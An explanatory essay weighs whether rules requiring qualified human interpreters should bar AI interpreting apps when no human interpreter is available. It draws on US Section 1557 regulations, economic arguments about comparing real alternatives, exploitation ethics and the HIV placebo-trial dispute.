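# Restricting AI where no human is available: weighing imperfect AI against the real alternative

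## The question, and the interpreting rules that raise it

Many rules allow the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in sensitive work, such as interpreting for a patient or giving therapy, only if a qualified person does the work or checks the result. Such a rule is a human requirement. It works as intended when a qualified person is available, but when nobody is, people get some other kind of help or none, and it becomes unclear what to compare the AI with. The same problem arises in health advice, eye screening and legal help, but most of the evidence comes from medical interpreting.

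Suppose a woman whose main language is Vietnamese comes to a clinic in the United States because she has felt dizzy for a week. She knows perhaps fifty words of English, and the doctor speaks no Vietnamese. He calls the clinic's telephone interpreting service, but after ten minutes nobody has come on the line. The woman's ten-year-old daughter, who speaks both languages, is in the room. The doctor needs to know which tablets the woman takes, how many at a time, and whether she could be pregnant, and then he has to explain a change of dose. He can keep waiting, send her home with a new appointment, get by on gestures and her few words of English, ask the daughter to interpret, or use an app on his phone that translates speech between the two languages.

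### Interpreters, translators and whoever is in the room

Interpreting converts speech or signing from one language into another, and translation converts writing. The State of Oregon's *What are "language assistance services"?* treats them as separate professions and says that being bilingual alone does not qualify someone for either. A translator has the whole text and time to look up words and have a second reader check the draft, whereas an interpreter has only a few seconds after the speaker stops, and the patient replies before anyone can revise.

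A professional interpreter is trained and works in person, by phone or by video. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who interprets because they are at hand, such as a husband, a daughter or a receptionist who grew up with the language. US regulations have a category close to the professional, the "qualified interpreter", which is defined in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*. A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in speaking and understanding both languages and must follow accepted interpreter ethics, including confidentiality. They must also be able to interpret accurately and impartially, using any specialised vocabulary the visit needs, without omitting or adding anything, and while keeping the tone and emotional level of the original. The definition does not name any particular certificate.

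In a 2024 letter to health providers, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reads these words to mean that a person's own statement that they are proficient is not enough. The letter adds that if the interpreter and patient know each other, the clinic should generally ask for someone else, to protect confidentiality. So the daughter would be a poor choice even if she were an adult with a degree in Vietnamese.

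In the US, patients like her mother are said to have limited English proficiency, meaning that English is not their main language and they have limited ability to read, write, speak or understand it. The limit can depend on the task. Someone may chat comfortably with the receptionist but struggle to follow the doctor's instructions on dosing. Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), of the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, report in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* that over 25.6 million people in the United States have limited English proficiency.

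### How an AI interpreter works

The app on the doctor's phone is an AI interpreter, which usually works in three stages. Speech recognition software transcribes what the doctor says, a translation model turns the transcript into Vietnamese text, and a speech synthesiser reads the Vietnamese aloud. The patient's answer goes through the same stages in the other direction. Each stage works from the previous one's output, so an error in one carries into the next. If the software transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty milligrams", the translation of "fifty" may be flawless and the voice will sound no different. Some newer systems use a single speech-to-speech model, which removes the handovers between stages but may also remove the written transcript in which a bilingual reader could have spotted the error.

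In principle, a person could check each sentence before the patient hears it. That person would have to understand both languages and compare the doctor's words with the software's translation while the doctor and patient wait. Anyone who can do that could interpret the visit faster themselves, so live review doesn't solve the lack of an interpreter. Weaker checks do exist. The doctor can read the English transcript of his own words and catch a misheard dose. Some tools can translate their output back into English, which exposes some errors but misses a wrong word that happens to translate back into the right one. A reviewer can also check a recording the next day, but by then the woman has gone home and taken the tablets.

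A clinic can hold a written discharge sheet for an hour, or a day, until a translator has corrected it. Requiring human review of machine output therefore makes good sense for the sheet but very little for a conversation, and the US rule was written with documents in mind.

### What the US rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-reform law, prohibits discrimination on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The ban on national-origin discrimination covers language. According to Youdelman and de Kervor, the section applies to virtually every organisation in the health system, from hospitals and clinicians' offices to nursing homes, insurers and state agencies. HHS published its current regulations under the section in May 2024, and they took effect on 5 July.

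Section 92.201 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a clinic to take "reasonable steps" to give each such patient meaningful access to its services. The language help must be free, accurate and timely, and must protect the patient's privacy and independence in making decisions. When a visit calls for interpreting, the clinic must offer a qualified interpreter, whom the patient may decline. A phone interpreter counts if the sound is clear and comes through in real time without lags, so the doctor was right to call the interpreter line.

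The same section restricts who else may interpret. The clinic may not make the woman bring her own interpreter or pay for one. Apart from a narrow exception for emergencies, it may not rely on an unqualified adult, unqualified staff, or a child. A second exception lets an adult companion interpret if the patient requests it in private with a qualified interpreter present, so a clinic that cannot reach an interpreter cannot use it. This second exception does not cover children. The emergency exception requires an imminent threat to safety, and a week of dizziness is unlikely to count as one, so the daughter probably cannot interpret.

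Section 92.201 has no provision for an ordinary visit in which no interpreter answers the phone, so it gives the doctor no guidance on how to proceed. The clinic still has a duty to offer an interpreter and is not meeting it. It is less certain that HHS would treat this as a violation, because the underlying duty is only to take reasonable steps. In judging compliance, HHS gives substantial weight to the nature and importance of the communication, and it may consider other factors such as the clinic's written procedures.

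A separate paragraph of the rule lets a clinic use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A clinic can therefore send out a parking notice unreviewed, but not instructions for a blood thinner. Nguyen (2026), a lawyer who advises health companies, points out in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* that many documents in a healthcare setting will meet at least one of these conditions. Nguyen also notes that when HHS wrote the 2024 rule, it declined a request to require human review of all machine translation. HHS also declined to require clinics to tell patients about machine translation. In the later letter, it took the softer position that patients should be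 warned of possible errors when a translation goes out without review.

### Where speech falls in the rule

It is unclear whether these rules cover the app. The Code of Federal Regulations defines machine translation as automated translation that is "text-based", "sometimes with an option for audio input or output". An app that converts speech to text, translates the text and reads it out arguably fits that definition. Read literally, the definition does not cover a single model that translates speech directly into speech, although the patient would notice no difference. The review requirement also refers to "text" and "source documents or materials", and the reviewer it names is a translator, whom the definitions require to be qualified in written language.

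Informed readers disagree about how the rules apply to AI. Youdelman and de Kervor think the review requirement covers speech-based tools. Nguyen concludes that the framework neither clearly includes nor clearly excludes AI because it was written without generative AI in mind. HHS wrote in its letter that the issues around machine translation often arise with documents, but its example of a permissible urgent use is an ambulance technician communicating with a patient.

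If the review requirement covers speech, a question about tablets needs a human check that nobody can carry out in time, so the rule effectively bans AI interpreting for anything that matters. If it does not, only the general duty applies to the app. Software can hardly be a "qualified interpreter", since the definition describes someone with demonstrated proficiency and professional ethics, so a clinic that offered only the app would still be in breach. But once the clinic has tried to offer a person and failed, nothing in the section clearly forbids the doctor from using the app on his phone. The paragraph on restricted helpers lists adults, children and staff but not software, so on this second reading the rule explicitly excludes the daughter but does not clearly address the app. Nguyen's practical advice is more cautious, allowing AI to assist but not to replace a qualified human where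 the law requires meaningful access.

### The rule in late 2026

The wording of section 92.201 has not changed in the past year. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, struck out parts of the 2024 regulations to the extent that they treated gender identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). When HHS announced the notice, it committed to keep enforcing the national-origin protections. The 2025 executive order that made English the official language did not change section 92.201 either.

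A larger change came under an older law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any federally funded program. The department's regulations under Title VI used to cover policies with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. Language cases often depend on effect, because a clinic that serves everyone in English may intend no harm but still shuts out a Vietnamese speaker. On 23 July 2026 HHS announced an immediate end to liability for such effects, known as disparate impact. People with claims of this kind now effectively have no recourse under Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), though LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, stresses that the change is limited to that law. When the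 Justice Department made the same change to its own regulations, the National Health Law Program objected in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that it took away a tool for people with limited English, among others.

Section 92.201 does not depend on those provisions. It states what a clinic must do, and a patient need not prove intent. It may still be open to challenge. The Mississippi court voided the gender-identity provisions because they went beyond Title IX, the education law from which Section 1557 takes its ban on sex discrimination. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI in the same way, so an opponent of the language duties could argue that they go beyond Title VI.

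HHS also plans to propose amendments to the Section 1557 regulations. The government's regulatory agenda of 3 July 2026 lists them but doesn't include their text. The Center for Reproductive Rights expects them to concern sex discrimination (*Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026). As of early December, HHS does not seem to have published any proposed text.

Some states have regulated AI directly, as Nguyen describes. Texas requires disclosure when AI plays a part in health services or treatment. California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, which was pending in the state senate in May 2026, would also exclude unreviewed AI from the definitions of "qualified interpreter" and "qualified translator". This would settle the ambiguity in California, and the doctor who gets no answer on the phone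 line would have one option fewer.

### Two yardsticks

Whether that is a good result for the woman in the clinic depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a professional interpreter would garble two sentences in a hundred during this visit, the app six and the daughter twenty. The app would make three times as many mistakes as the professional, which looks unacceptable, but fewer than a third as many as the daughter. If the doctor would otherwise send the woman home, the alternative is no conversation at all, and the two cannot be compared by counting garbled sentences. The question is whether to judge an AI tool against the person the rule requires or against what the patient would get without the tool.

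The real alternative, meaning what a person would get if the AI were not allowed, is also hard to determine. The interpreter might have picked up after twenty minutes. The clinic might have signed a contract with a second phone service, and might do so next year if the doctor has no app to fall back on. The doctor can't change the lack of an interpreter that day, but it is partly the result of choices made by whoever sets the clinic's budget.

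There are three main answers. The first is to compare the app with what patients would actually get without it, and to allow it wherever it does better. The second is to require a human even when none is available, because defenders of this rule expect a permitted substitute to weaken the pressure on clinics to provide the interpreters they owe patients. The third is a compromise, a fallback rule that lets a clinic use AI only when it cannot reach a qualified human, and only under conditions set in advance.

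## The case for judging AI against what people would otherwise get

Comparing an AI interpreter only with what the patient would really get applies an old argument from economics. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that free markets invest too little in invention. The economist Harold Demsetz framed his reply, *Information and Efficiency* (1969), as a critique of Arrow, but Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) interprets it as an attack on the much wider habit of describing an ideal, finding that an existing arrangement falls short of it, and concluding that the arrangement should go. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach". He wanted economists to compare arrangements that people could actually adopt, since "the relevant choice is between alternative real institutional arrangements".

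Thousands of professional interpreters are at work on any given afternoon, but none is on the line with the Vietnamese-speaking woman's doctor. During that visit, a professional interpreter is an ideal in Demsetz's sense.

Demsetz listed three mistakes that the nirvana approach invites, and each has a counterpart in the clinic. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes the list at the head of its chapter on him. A regulator makes the mistake he called "the grass is always greener" by seeing the app's errors and assuming that whatever replaces it will make fewer. "The free lunch" is the assumption that the better arrangement costs nothing, but a clinic that pays for more interpreter minutes has less to spend on nurses. "The people could be different" is the assumption that people will behave as the rule needs them to. A rule requiring a human would work much better if doctors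 with full waiting rooms stayed on the phone for forty minutes and families never offered to help.

People who criticize others for comparing an ideal with a real alternative can make the same mistake. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights purported to compare several institutions but examined only private property, and calls it a perfect example of this "nirvana approach". Supporters of AI can also make this mistake, for example by comparing a translation app at its best in a quiet room with a frightened ten-year-old interpreter.

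### Counting the harm on both sides

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave regulators a method for this kind of comparison in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. They call the harm that a measure aims to reduce the target risk, and any harm that the measure causes the countervailing risk. Chlorine in drinking water kills dangerous microbes but leaves by-products that may cause cancer, so a regulator who wants less chlorine has to count the infections that would result as well as the cancers it might prevent.

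Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by who bears them and whether they are of the same kind as the target risk. If the doctor has to put the app away and the daughter interprets instead, the patient exchanges one risk of a mistranslated dose for another, which Graham and Wiener call a risk offset. If the doctor sends the patient home, the risk of an untreated illness replaces the risk of a mistranslated dose, which they call a risk substitution.

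Permitting the app can also create a countervailing risk. Clinics that used to pay for interpreters may switch to software, shifting the danger of a bad translation from patients who had nobody to patients who had a professional. Graham and Wiener call this risk transfer. The method therefore doesn't favour AI as such, but it does rule out defending a ban by pointing only to the app's mistakes.

### Electricians and electrocutions

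The best-known evidence that a strict quality rule can leave people worse off comes from the licensing of trades. *Life, limbs, and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) describes licensing as the toughest form of occupational regulation, because it is illegal to work for pay in a licensed trade without first meeting the government's standards. Supporters argue that licensing keeps out bad workers, while critics argue that it may also keep out so many workers that some customers go without.

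A stricter rule for electricians can make their work safer and still leave more homes with dangerous wiring. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 households need wiring done. Under a loose rule, 90,000 hire an electrician, whose work is dangerous in one job per thousand, and the other 10,000 do it themselves, with five dangerous results per thousand. That makes 90 plus 50, or 140 dangerous homes. A stricter rule halves the electricians' failure rate but raises the price, so only 60,000 households hire one and 40,000 do it themselves. That makes 30 plus 200, or 230 dangerous homes.

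Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston looked for this effect in *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981). They compared US states across several licensed occupations to see whether stricter licensing went with fewer practitioners per head, and whether fewer practitioners went with worse results for the public. States with stricter licensing of electricians had fewer of them per head, and where electricians were scarcer, more people died by accidental electrocution. The natural explanation is that householders who could not find or afford an electrician did the work themselves or lived with bad wiring.

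The finding is a correlation across states, which differ in much besides their licensing rules. Rural states may have fewer electricians per head and also more farm machinery near overhead lines. A state may also tighten its licensing in response to accidents. Some accidental electrocutions happen on power lines or at industrial sites, where a household electrician would have made no difference. The study shows that the effect is plausible, but it does not establish how many deaths a given licensing rule causes. Kleiner and Park's later work concerns electricians' safety on the job, not the safety of the people whose houses they wire.

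Licensing also directly reduces the number of electricians, while a human requirement leaves every interpreter in work and excludes only software. The requirement therefore harms patients at visits that no interpreter would have reached anyway, where a daughter may interpret for her parent just as a householder may do the wiring when no electrician is available. The number of such visits matters far more than the electrician data.

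### Can imperfect help be wrong if no help is permissible?

Even if the app is better than the real alternative, some people would still feel that the clinic does wrong by offering it, since the woman deserves an interpreter. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle about exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Suppose a trader drives in with generators after a hurricane and sells them at inflated prices. His customers are glad to buy, yet most people blame him and not the millions who stayed home and helped nobody. The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians cites the economist Joan Robinson's remark that workers whom capitalists exploit are miserable, but far less so than people whom nobody bothers to exploit.

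Alan Wertheimer called the thought behind the puzzle the non-worseness claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it, dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them when one has a right not to deal at all, and when the deal benefits both sides, has their consent and harms no outsider. Applied to the clinic, the argument runs like this:

1. The clinic may permissibly give the patient no language help.
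2. The app leaves her better off than no help would, she agrees to it, and nobody else loses by it.
3. An option that is better for her and worse for nobody cannot be morally worse than a permissible one.
4. So the clinic does nothing wrong by giving her the app.

The argument is valid, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim it rests on. Wertheimer himself rejected that claim (Faraci 2019, *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*). Even someone who accepts it could conclude that neglect is worse than it looks, and that people who did nothing to help deserve some of the blame, rather than that exploiters are better than they look.

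Faraci objects that welfare is not the only thing that matters. He imagines an employer who could easily pay more but gives a desperate worker only a small fraction of the money the work brings in. The worker is better off with the job than without it, but the employer keeps an unfair share of what they produce. She owes the worker a fair share because they produce it together. Faraci concedes that if she were simply providing help, some help would be better than none. A volunteer clinic that uses a translation app with a patient it treats for free comes close to simply providing help. A hospital that uses one to avoid paying an interpreter, while billing the insurer in full, looks more like the employer.

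The consent in the second step is also less reliable than it appears, because the woman can agree to the app only through the app itself or through her daughter.

The view under examination can survive all this because it is a view about rules. Wertheimer rejected the non-worseness claim but defended a narrower principle, described in Wenner (2014), *Against Permitted Exploitation in Developing World Research Agreements*. If a deal serves the weaker party's interests, harms nobody outside it, and the weaker party chooses it freely, rationally and with good information, then a third party is wrong to block it, even if the stronger party behaves badly in making it. Faraci also defends both claims as consistent: the employer acts wrongly, and outsiders should not do anything that would make her withdraw the job. In the clinic example, the hospital may be at fault for having no interpreter, and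 the government may still make things worse by forbidding the app.

Wenner describes how the company Discovery Labs planned to test Surfaxin, a treatment for a life-threatening breathing disorder of newborns, against a placebo in Latin America, although effective treatments already existed in richer countries. After an outcry, the company redesigned the trial to compare its drug with an existing treatment and ran it in high-income countries instead. The objectors had a good case, but the change did not help the Latin American communities, which never received the medical equipment and training that the original plan had promised. None of their sick infants got the drug.

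Wenner still opposes Wertheimer's principle. She argues that the Surfaxin case shows only the danger of objecting to one deal at a time. A minimum wage works because it binds every employer, so no worker can undercut the others. Similarly, a rule binding every drug company could raise what host communities receive without driving the trials away. She cites an estimate that a full testing programme for a tuberculosis treatment costs 26.6 million dollars in an established economy and 9.9 million in a developing one, so companies could pay more and still save money. If interpreting works the same way, a firm rule for every clinic could improve what patients would otherwise get.

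### When the provider may not give nothing

The most direct reply to the non-worseness claim is that a clinic can have a duty to help, whereas the passing trader had no obligation to bring generators. The claim depends on giving nothing being permissible, and it isn't for a provider with that duty. Section 1557 puts US clinics that take federal money under such a duty, so they cannot excuse the app by saying they might have offered no help at all.

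Medical researchers have argued over a similar question for decades. Trials usually need equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, and the dispute is over where that uncertainty has to exist. If only local conditions count, researchers may give a placebo wherever patients would otherwise go untreated. London's *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research* favours a broader comparison across clinical settings, because the narrow one lets researchers exploit deprivation. *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* argues from human rights law that the core obligations of the right to health set a minimum standard for control groups. On either account, poor local care does not determine what care people are owed.

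On the other side of the argument, Malmqvist's *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?* (2016) describes a puzzle in research ethics. Companies aren't required to run trials in poor countries, however much patients there would gain, but they may not run exploitative trials that those same patients would welcome. A drug company choosing where to hold a trial has no prior duty to any particular village, whereas a hospital has a duty to the patient in front of it.

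What the duty requires depends on who has it and when. It clearly applies to the hospital's managers, who decide months ahead which telephone services to buy. It applies only in part to the doctor, because after ten minutes of ringing he cannot supply a professional, and no duty can require him to. He must still do the best he can for her, and if the app is the best help available, that duty is a reason to use it.

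The duty is weaker outside institutions that receive federal money. *Language Assistance Services in Nonfederally Funded Safety-Net Medical Clinics*, a national survey of free, charitable and faith-based clinics, found that most relied on ad hoc interpreters and that most used Google Translate. No one has to open a free clinic, so the first step of the argument nearly holds for these clinics. It holds less well once a doctor there has taken on a patient, because a doctor who begins treatment must then treat the patient with care. The objection barely applies to a company that sells a translation app to the public.

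The duty also changes the regulator's position. Faraci's reason for leaving the unfair employer alone assumes that outsiders may not force her to hire on fair terms, because she was free not to hire at all, and that any pressure would make her withdraw the offer. Neither assumption is safe for a hospital. Government may compel it to provide interpreters, and it is unlikely to close over the cost of a telephone contract. So the case for tolerating the app is weakest where enforcement would produce an interpreter, as with Spanish on a weekday morning, and much stronger for a rare language in the middle of the night.

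### The argument applied to AI

In January 2026 Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, made this argument in a *New York Times* essay, which Up@dawn 2.0 (2026) reproduces. He quotes an old saying, "Don't compare me to the Almighty, compare me to the alternative." He describes the alternative in health care as a system that fails too many patients, costs too much and frustrates everybody. The essay's title, as given in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), is an instruction to stop worrying.

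Wachter treats AI inside insulin pumps and surgical robots as a special case, because mistakes there can be catastrophic and a physician can do little to check the result. For tools that patients use directly in diagnosis and psychotherapy, he wants regulation that ensures accuracy and effectiveness. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he praises progress so far and gives the example of the digital scribe, which records a visit and drafts notes that a doctor can read and correct. The doctor in the Vietnamese woman's clinic cannot read the app's Vietnamese, so by Wachter's own test an AI interpreter needs more caution than a scribe does, however bad the alternative is.

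Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, make a stronger claim in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI already equals or beats physicians at several core tasks and may soon provide better care alone than physicians do, with or without AI to help them. Khosla's firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if readers agree. If they are right, the real alternative hardly matters, because AI would outperform the qualified human too. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution, citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement, which relies on measuring whether the right steps in care lead to good outcomes.

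The columnist Newton Emerson argues in *Lost in translation* (2026) that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places. This is a sensible point about the software, since emergency departments are noisy and rushed. But the case for using AI also depends on the alternative, which is often at its worst in an emergency department because patients arrive unannounced. A clinic that books its patients three weeks ahead can book an interpreter at the same time, so an app that is justified in an emergency department may not be justified there.

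Hospitals are interested too, and not always because no human is available. Carlow Nationalist's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (2026) reports that the Dublin hospital is exploring technology for patients with little or no English. Hiring interpreters 9,382 times in a year comes to about 26 times a day. The hospital has a language problem, and probably a cost problem, but for those thousands of visits the real alternative to AI was a hired interpreter.

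Companies also make this case. Healthcare Today's *Fixing language barriers in the NHS* (2026) is a podcast interview about AI interpreting with Kavita Parmar, co-founder of Word360, which sells language services to health providers. She knows the market well, but her company profits if the health service buys more of those services. That is a reason to ask for figures on how often patients go without an interpreter, preferably from a source with no commercial interest.

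### What the view has to show

To justify allowing AI, its supporters must first show that the real alternative is as bad as they claim at each visit. A national shortage of interpreters does not prove this for a clinic whose phone interpreters answer within a minute. Without AI, some patients get a professional interpreter, some get a capable adult cousin, and others get a child or nobody. Demsetz criticized comparing real arrangements with an ideal one, and an advocate who treats the worst of these outcomes as typical makes the opposite error by comparing AI with an unrealistically bad alternative.

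The AI also has to do better than that mixture, on the same kinds of visit and by a measure that includes privacy and missed symptoms as well as wrong words. Much of the research makes a different comparison. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested both on real clinic speech in six languages and found that the app made far more errors. That matters to any hospital considering replacing its interpreters with the app, but it doesn't show whether the app is better than a receptionist with school Spanish. Trials of therapy chatbots often compare them with no help at all, which doesn't show whether they are better than the imperfect help people might otherwise get.

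Finally, allowing AI must not make the alternative worse. Wertheimer's principle protects only deals that harm nobody outside them, and a patient elsewhere who loses her interpreter because the hospital now has an app is harmed by a deal she had no part in. Displacement is this loss of human service among people who would otherwise have had it. Displacing a few patients might be acceptable if the app helps many who had nobody. How many is too many depends on how much worse the app is than a professional and how much better it is than the daughter.

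## The case for requiring a human anyway

A rule that allows only human interpreters will sometimes leave the Vietnamese-speaking woman with worse help than the doctor's phone could have given her, as people who defend such rules know. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, Lopez Vera (2026) is concerned that clinics will routinely use AI in place of qualified interpreters, and so come to treat a lower standard of care as normal for patients who prefer a language other than English. She sets aside whether AI is better than no interpreting at all.

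Defenders differ in how strict they are. Lopez Vera accepts AI as a supplement when no professional is available, in low-risk conversations and under enforceable standards for accuracy and privacy. In *Beyond translation* (2026), Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues require a professional for consent, complex diagnoses and end-of-life care, and want clinicians to stop and defer to an interpreter whenever they doubt that the patient has understood. That is sound advice for a hospital with interpreters on call, but it doesn't help the doctor whose call to an interpreter goes unanswered. Nisar, a doctor and researcher in Queensland, argues in *The critical role of interpreters in patient care* (2026) that neither AI nor a family member is a substitute for a professional. She cites an analysis of international studies that found no evidence that AI tools can safely support live consultations.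 Interpreters' associations also defend the requirement, and their members stand to lose work if it is dropped. That is a reason to check their arguments, but many people who earn nothing from interpreting make the same ones.

### What the clinic owes and what it can give today

The right to language help is older than Section 1557. The legislative analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1242* (2026) trace it to Title VI and to *Lau v. Nichols*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision. They read *Lau* as establishing that the ban on national-origin discrimination covers discrimination against people who cannot speak or understand English.

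If the woman has a right to an interpreter, the clinic doesn't satisfy it by providing something better than her daughter's interpreting, because relying on the daughter would also violate that right. An employer who legally owes a worker 15 dollars an hour and pays 9 cannot defend himself by pointing out that the firm across the street pays 6. For the same reason, the non-worseness claim does not protect a clinic that has a duty to help.

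The best reply accepts all of this. The worker's right settles what his employer owes him, but an employer who has only 9 dollars that day should still pay the 9 and owe the other 6. A law against partial payment would uphold the principle but leave the worker worse off. Similarly, the doctor can use the app while the clinic remains in breach. The patient's wishes also matter. The federal rule already lets her decline an interpreter, and a ban on the app would remove a choice she might want.

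Defenders can answer that an unpaid wage remains a recorded debt, whereas nobody bills a clinic for failing to provide an interpreter. Enforcement is certainly weak. According to analyses on CalMatters, public bodies have not implemented, monitored or enforced all the language requirements in federal and state law. The analyses cite a complaint to HHS alleging that local agencies in five California counties, including Los Angeles, relied on volunteers and poor Google Translate output for COVID-19 services when they should have hired qualified interpreters. Without checks, clinics could easily treat a permitted substitute as full compliance. This is a serious concern, but a regulator could address much of it by allowing a translation app while still recording each use as a failure to supply an interpreter.

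### The dispute over HIV trials

The argument over local standards of care in medical trials intensified in 1997. A trial called Protocol 076 had shown that zidovudine (AZT) could prevent most transmission of HIV from mother to child. The mothers took it during pregnancy and labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?* (Bayer, 1998) reports that 8.3% of babies in the treated group contracted the virus, against 25.5% in the placebo group. The drug alone cost 800 dollars per patient, far beyond the means of the countries where most of the 580,000 newly infected infants were born each year. Researchers therefore began testing shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In 15 of 16 trials, nine of them paid for by the US government, some of the women received a placebo, although doctors in rich countries already had a treatment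 that worked.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, physicians at the advocacy group Public Citizen, criticized the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and argued that researchers should compare the short course with the full one, so that every woman got a drug. In an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell (1997) objected to the standard of comparison. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for research on people, then promised every patient in a study the "best proven" treatment, but some researchers took "best" to mean the local standard of care. Angell compared their reasoning with the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and continued after penicillin became available. The study's defenders had also said that the men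 would probably not have been treated anyway.

The government's defence changed over a few months. Angell quotes a July 1997 statement in which Harold Varmus and David Satcher, the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noted that normal care at the trial sites included no HIV prevention. Bayer reports that by October the same two officials were calling it "too simple" to argue that a placebo added no risk for women who would otherwise have had no care. In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*, Varmus and Satcher (1997) argued instead that nobody had proved the full course worked in poorer settings, that those countries could not afford it, and that a placebo group would show definitively whether the cheap course was safe and effective there.

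In February 1998 a trial in Thailand found that a short course of zidovudine cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV by 51%. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (Studdert and Brennan, 1998) reports that researchers then stopped giving placebos there and in Côte d'Ivoire, and that both sides of the dispute over placebo trials said the result vindicated them.

Angell's principle, applied to the clinic, means judging its interpreting service against a professional interpreter, even if one is rarely available by phone. Lurie and Wolfe's proposal corresponds to a non-inferiority test, which would show whether AI is worse than a professional by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Varmus and Satcher's reasoning points to testing AI against the help the clinic's patients now get, because the doctor has to choose between the two. Researchers can run both kinds of test on interpreting without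 depriving any patient of help. For example, they could record visits at which relatives interpret and later play the same speech to the app.

The precedent supports a human requirement less than it first seems to, at least as a guide to what the doctor may do. The AZT researchers could afford the drug for the limited number of women in their trials, and they withheld it. The doctor has no interpreter to withhold, so Angell's charge applies to the manager who could have bought a second phone contract. Angell was also objecting to using people to gain knowledge that would benefit others, whereas the doctor uses the app for the woman's own sake.

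The app corresponds to the short course of AZT, and sending her home corresponds to the placebo. The critics did not object to the short course, even though the AIDS researcher Jeffrey Laurence predicted that cheaper regimens were certain to work less well than the standard one. Public Citizen's *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials* blamed unnecessary infections on governments that had failed to introduce short courses five years earlier. So the people who fought hardest against the local standard of care also wanted patients to have a cheaper substitute as soon as possible.

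Affordability is one difference between the cases that favours requiring a human. Bayer rejects the comparison of the AZT trials with Tuskegee partly because the men at Tuskegee went without a treatment their society could afford, whereas most of the countries in the AZT trials could not afford the full course. In affordability, professional interpreting in the United States is closer to penicillin than to the full course of AZT.

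### Who caused the shortage

Bayer concludes that the real wrong was a world economy that put an effective treatment out of poor women's reach, and that in a just world the disputed trials would have been unnecessary. The funding argument for requiring a human has the same form. Clinics lack interpreters because somebody decided not to pay for them. If a regulator treats that lack as a given, a hospital can make itself eligible to use the cheaper tool by cutting its interpreting budget.

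Money affects who gets an interpreter. In an Australian study of hearing clinics, Nisar and her co-researchers found that clinicians with access to free interpreting services were far more likely to use them. Where nobody funds the service, patients sometimes have to pay, and many go without.

The reply is that a government can fine the hospital without forbidding the app. Forbidding the app is an odd way to pressure whoever controls the budget, because it harms the patient first, and the patient may be unable to complain in English. This kind of pressure has also worked poorly in the past. For decades after Title VI was enacted in 1964, clinics had no translation app to fall back on, yet many still relied on relatives and receptionists to interpret.

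A defender can say that the app will relieve the pressure more than a child ever did, because it is cheap and always available and looks like a proper service. The funding argument works only if this prediction is true, which depends on how hospitals behave once they have the software. If hospitals would buy no more interpreting under a ban than without one, patients would lose the app and get nothing in return.

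### California's attempt at a strict rule

California came close to passing a human requirement with no exceptions. The last text of Assembly Bill 1242, dated 9 July 2025 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1242* (2026), would have required the state to use qualified interpreters for any language help it gave to people with limited English proficiency. It defines a qualified interpreter much as the federal rule does, but excludes anyone who interprets with a machine or AI unless a person reviews and corrects the result before it reaches its audience. The text makes no exception for visits when no interpreter can be found. Since nobody can correct live speech in time, the bill would in effect have banned AI interpreting wherever it applied.

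The bill's definitions covered only the work of the California Health and Human Services Agency and its departments, which include public health and the state hospitals. The doctor's clinic would have stayed under the ambiguous federal rule unless the agency ran it. The drafting was also loose. Read literally, the exclusion of interpreting "using a machine or done online" could cover a human interpreter on a video call, although the same bill would have trained state staff to work with video interpreters.

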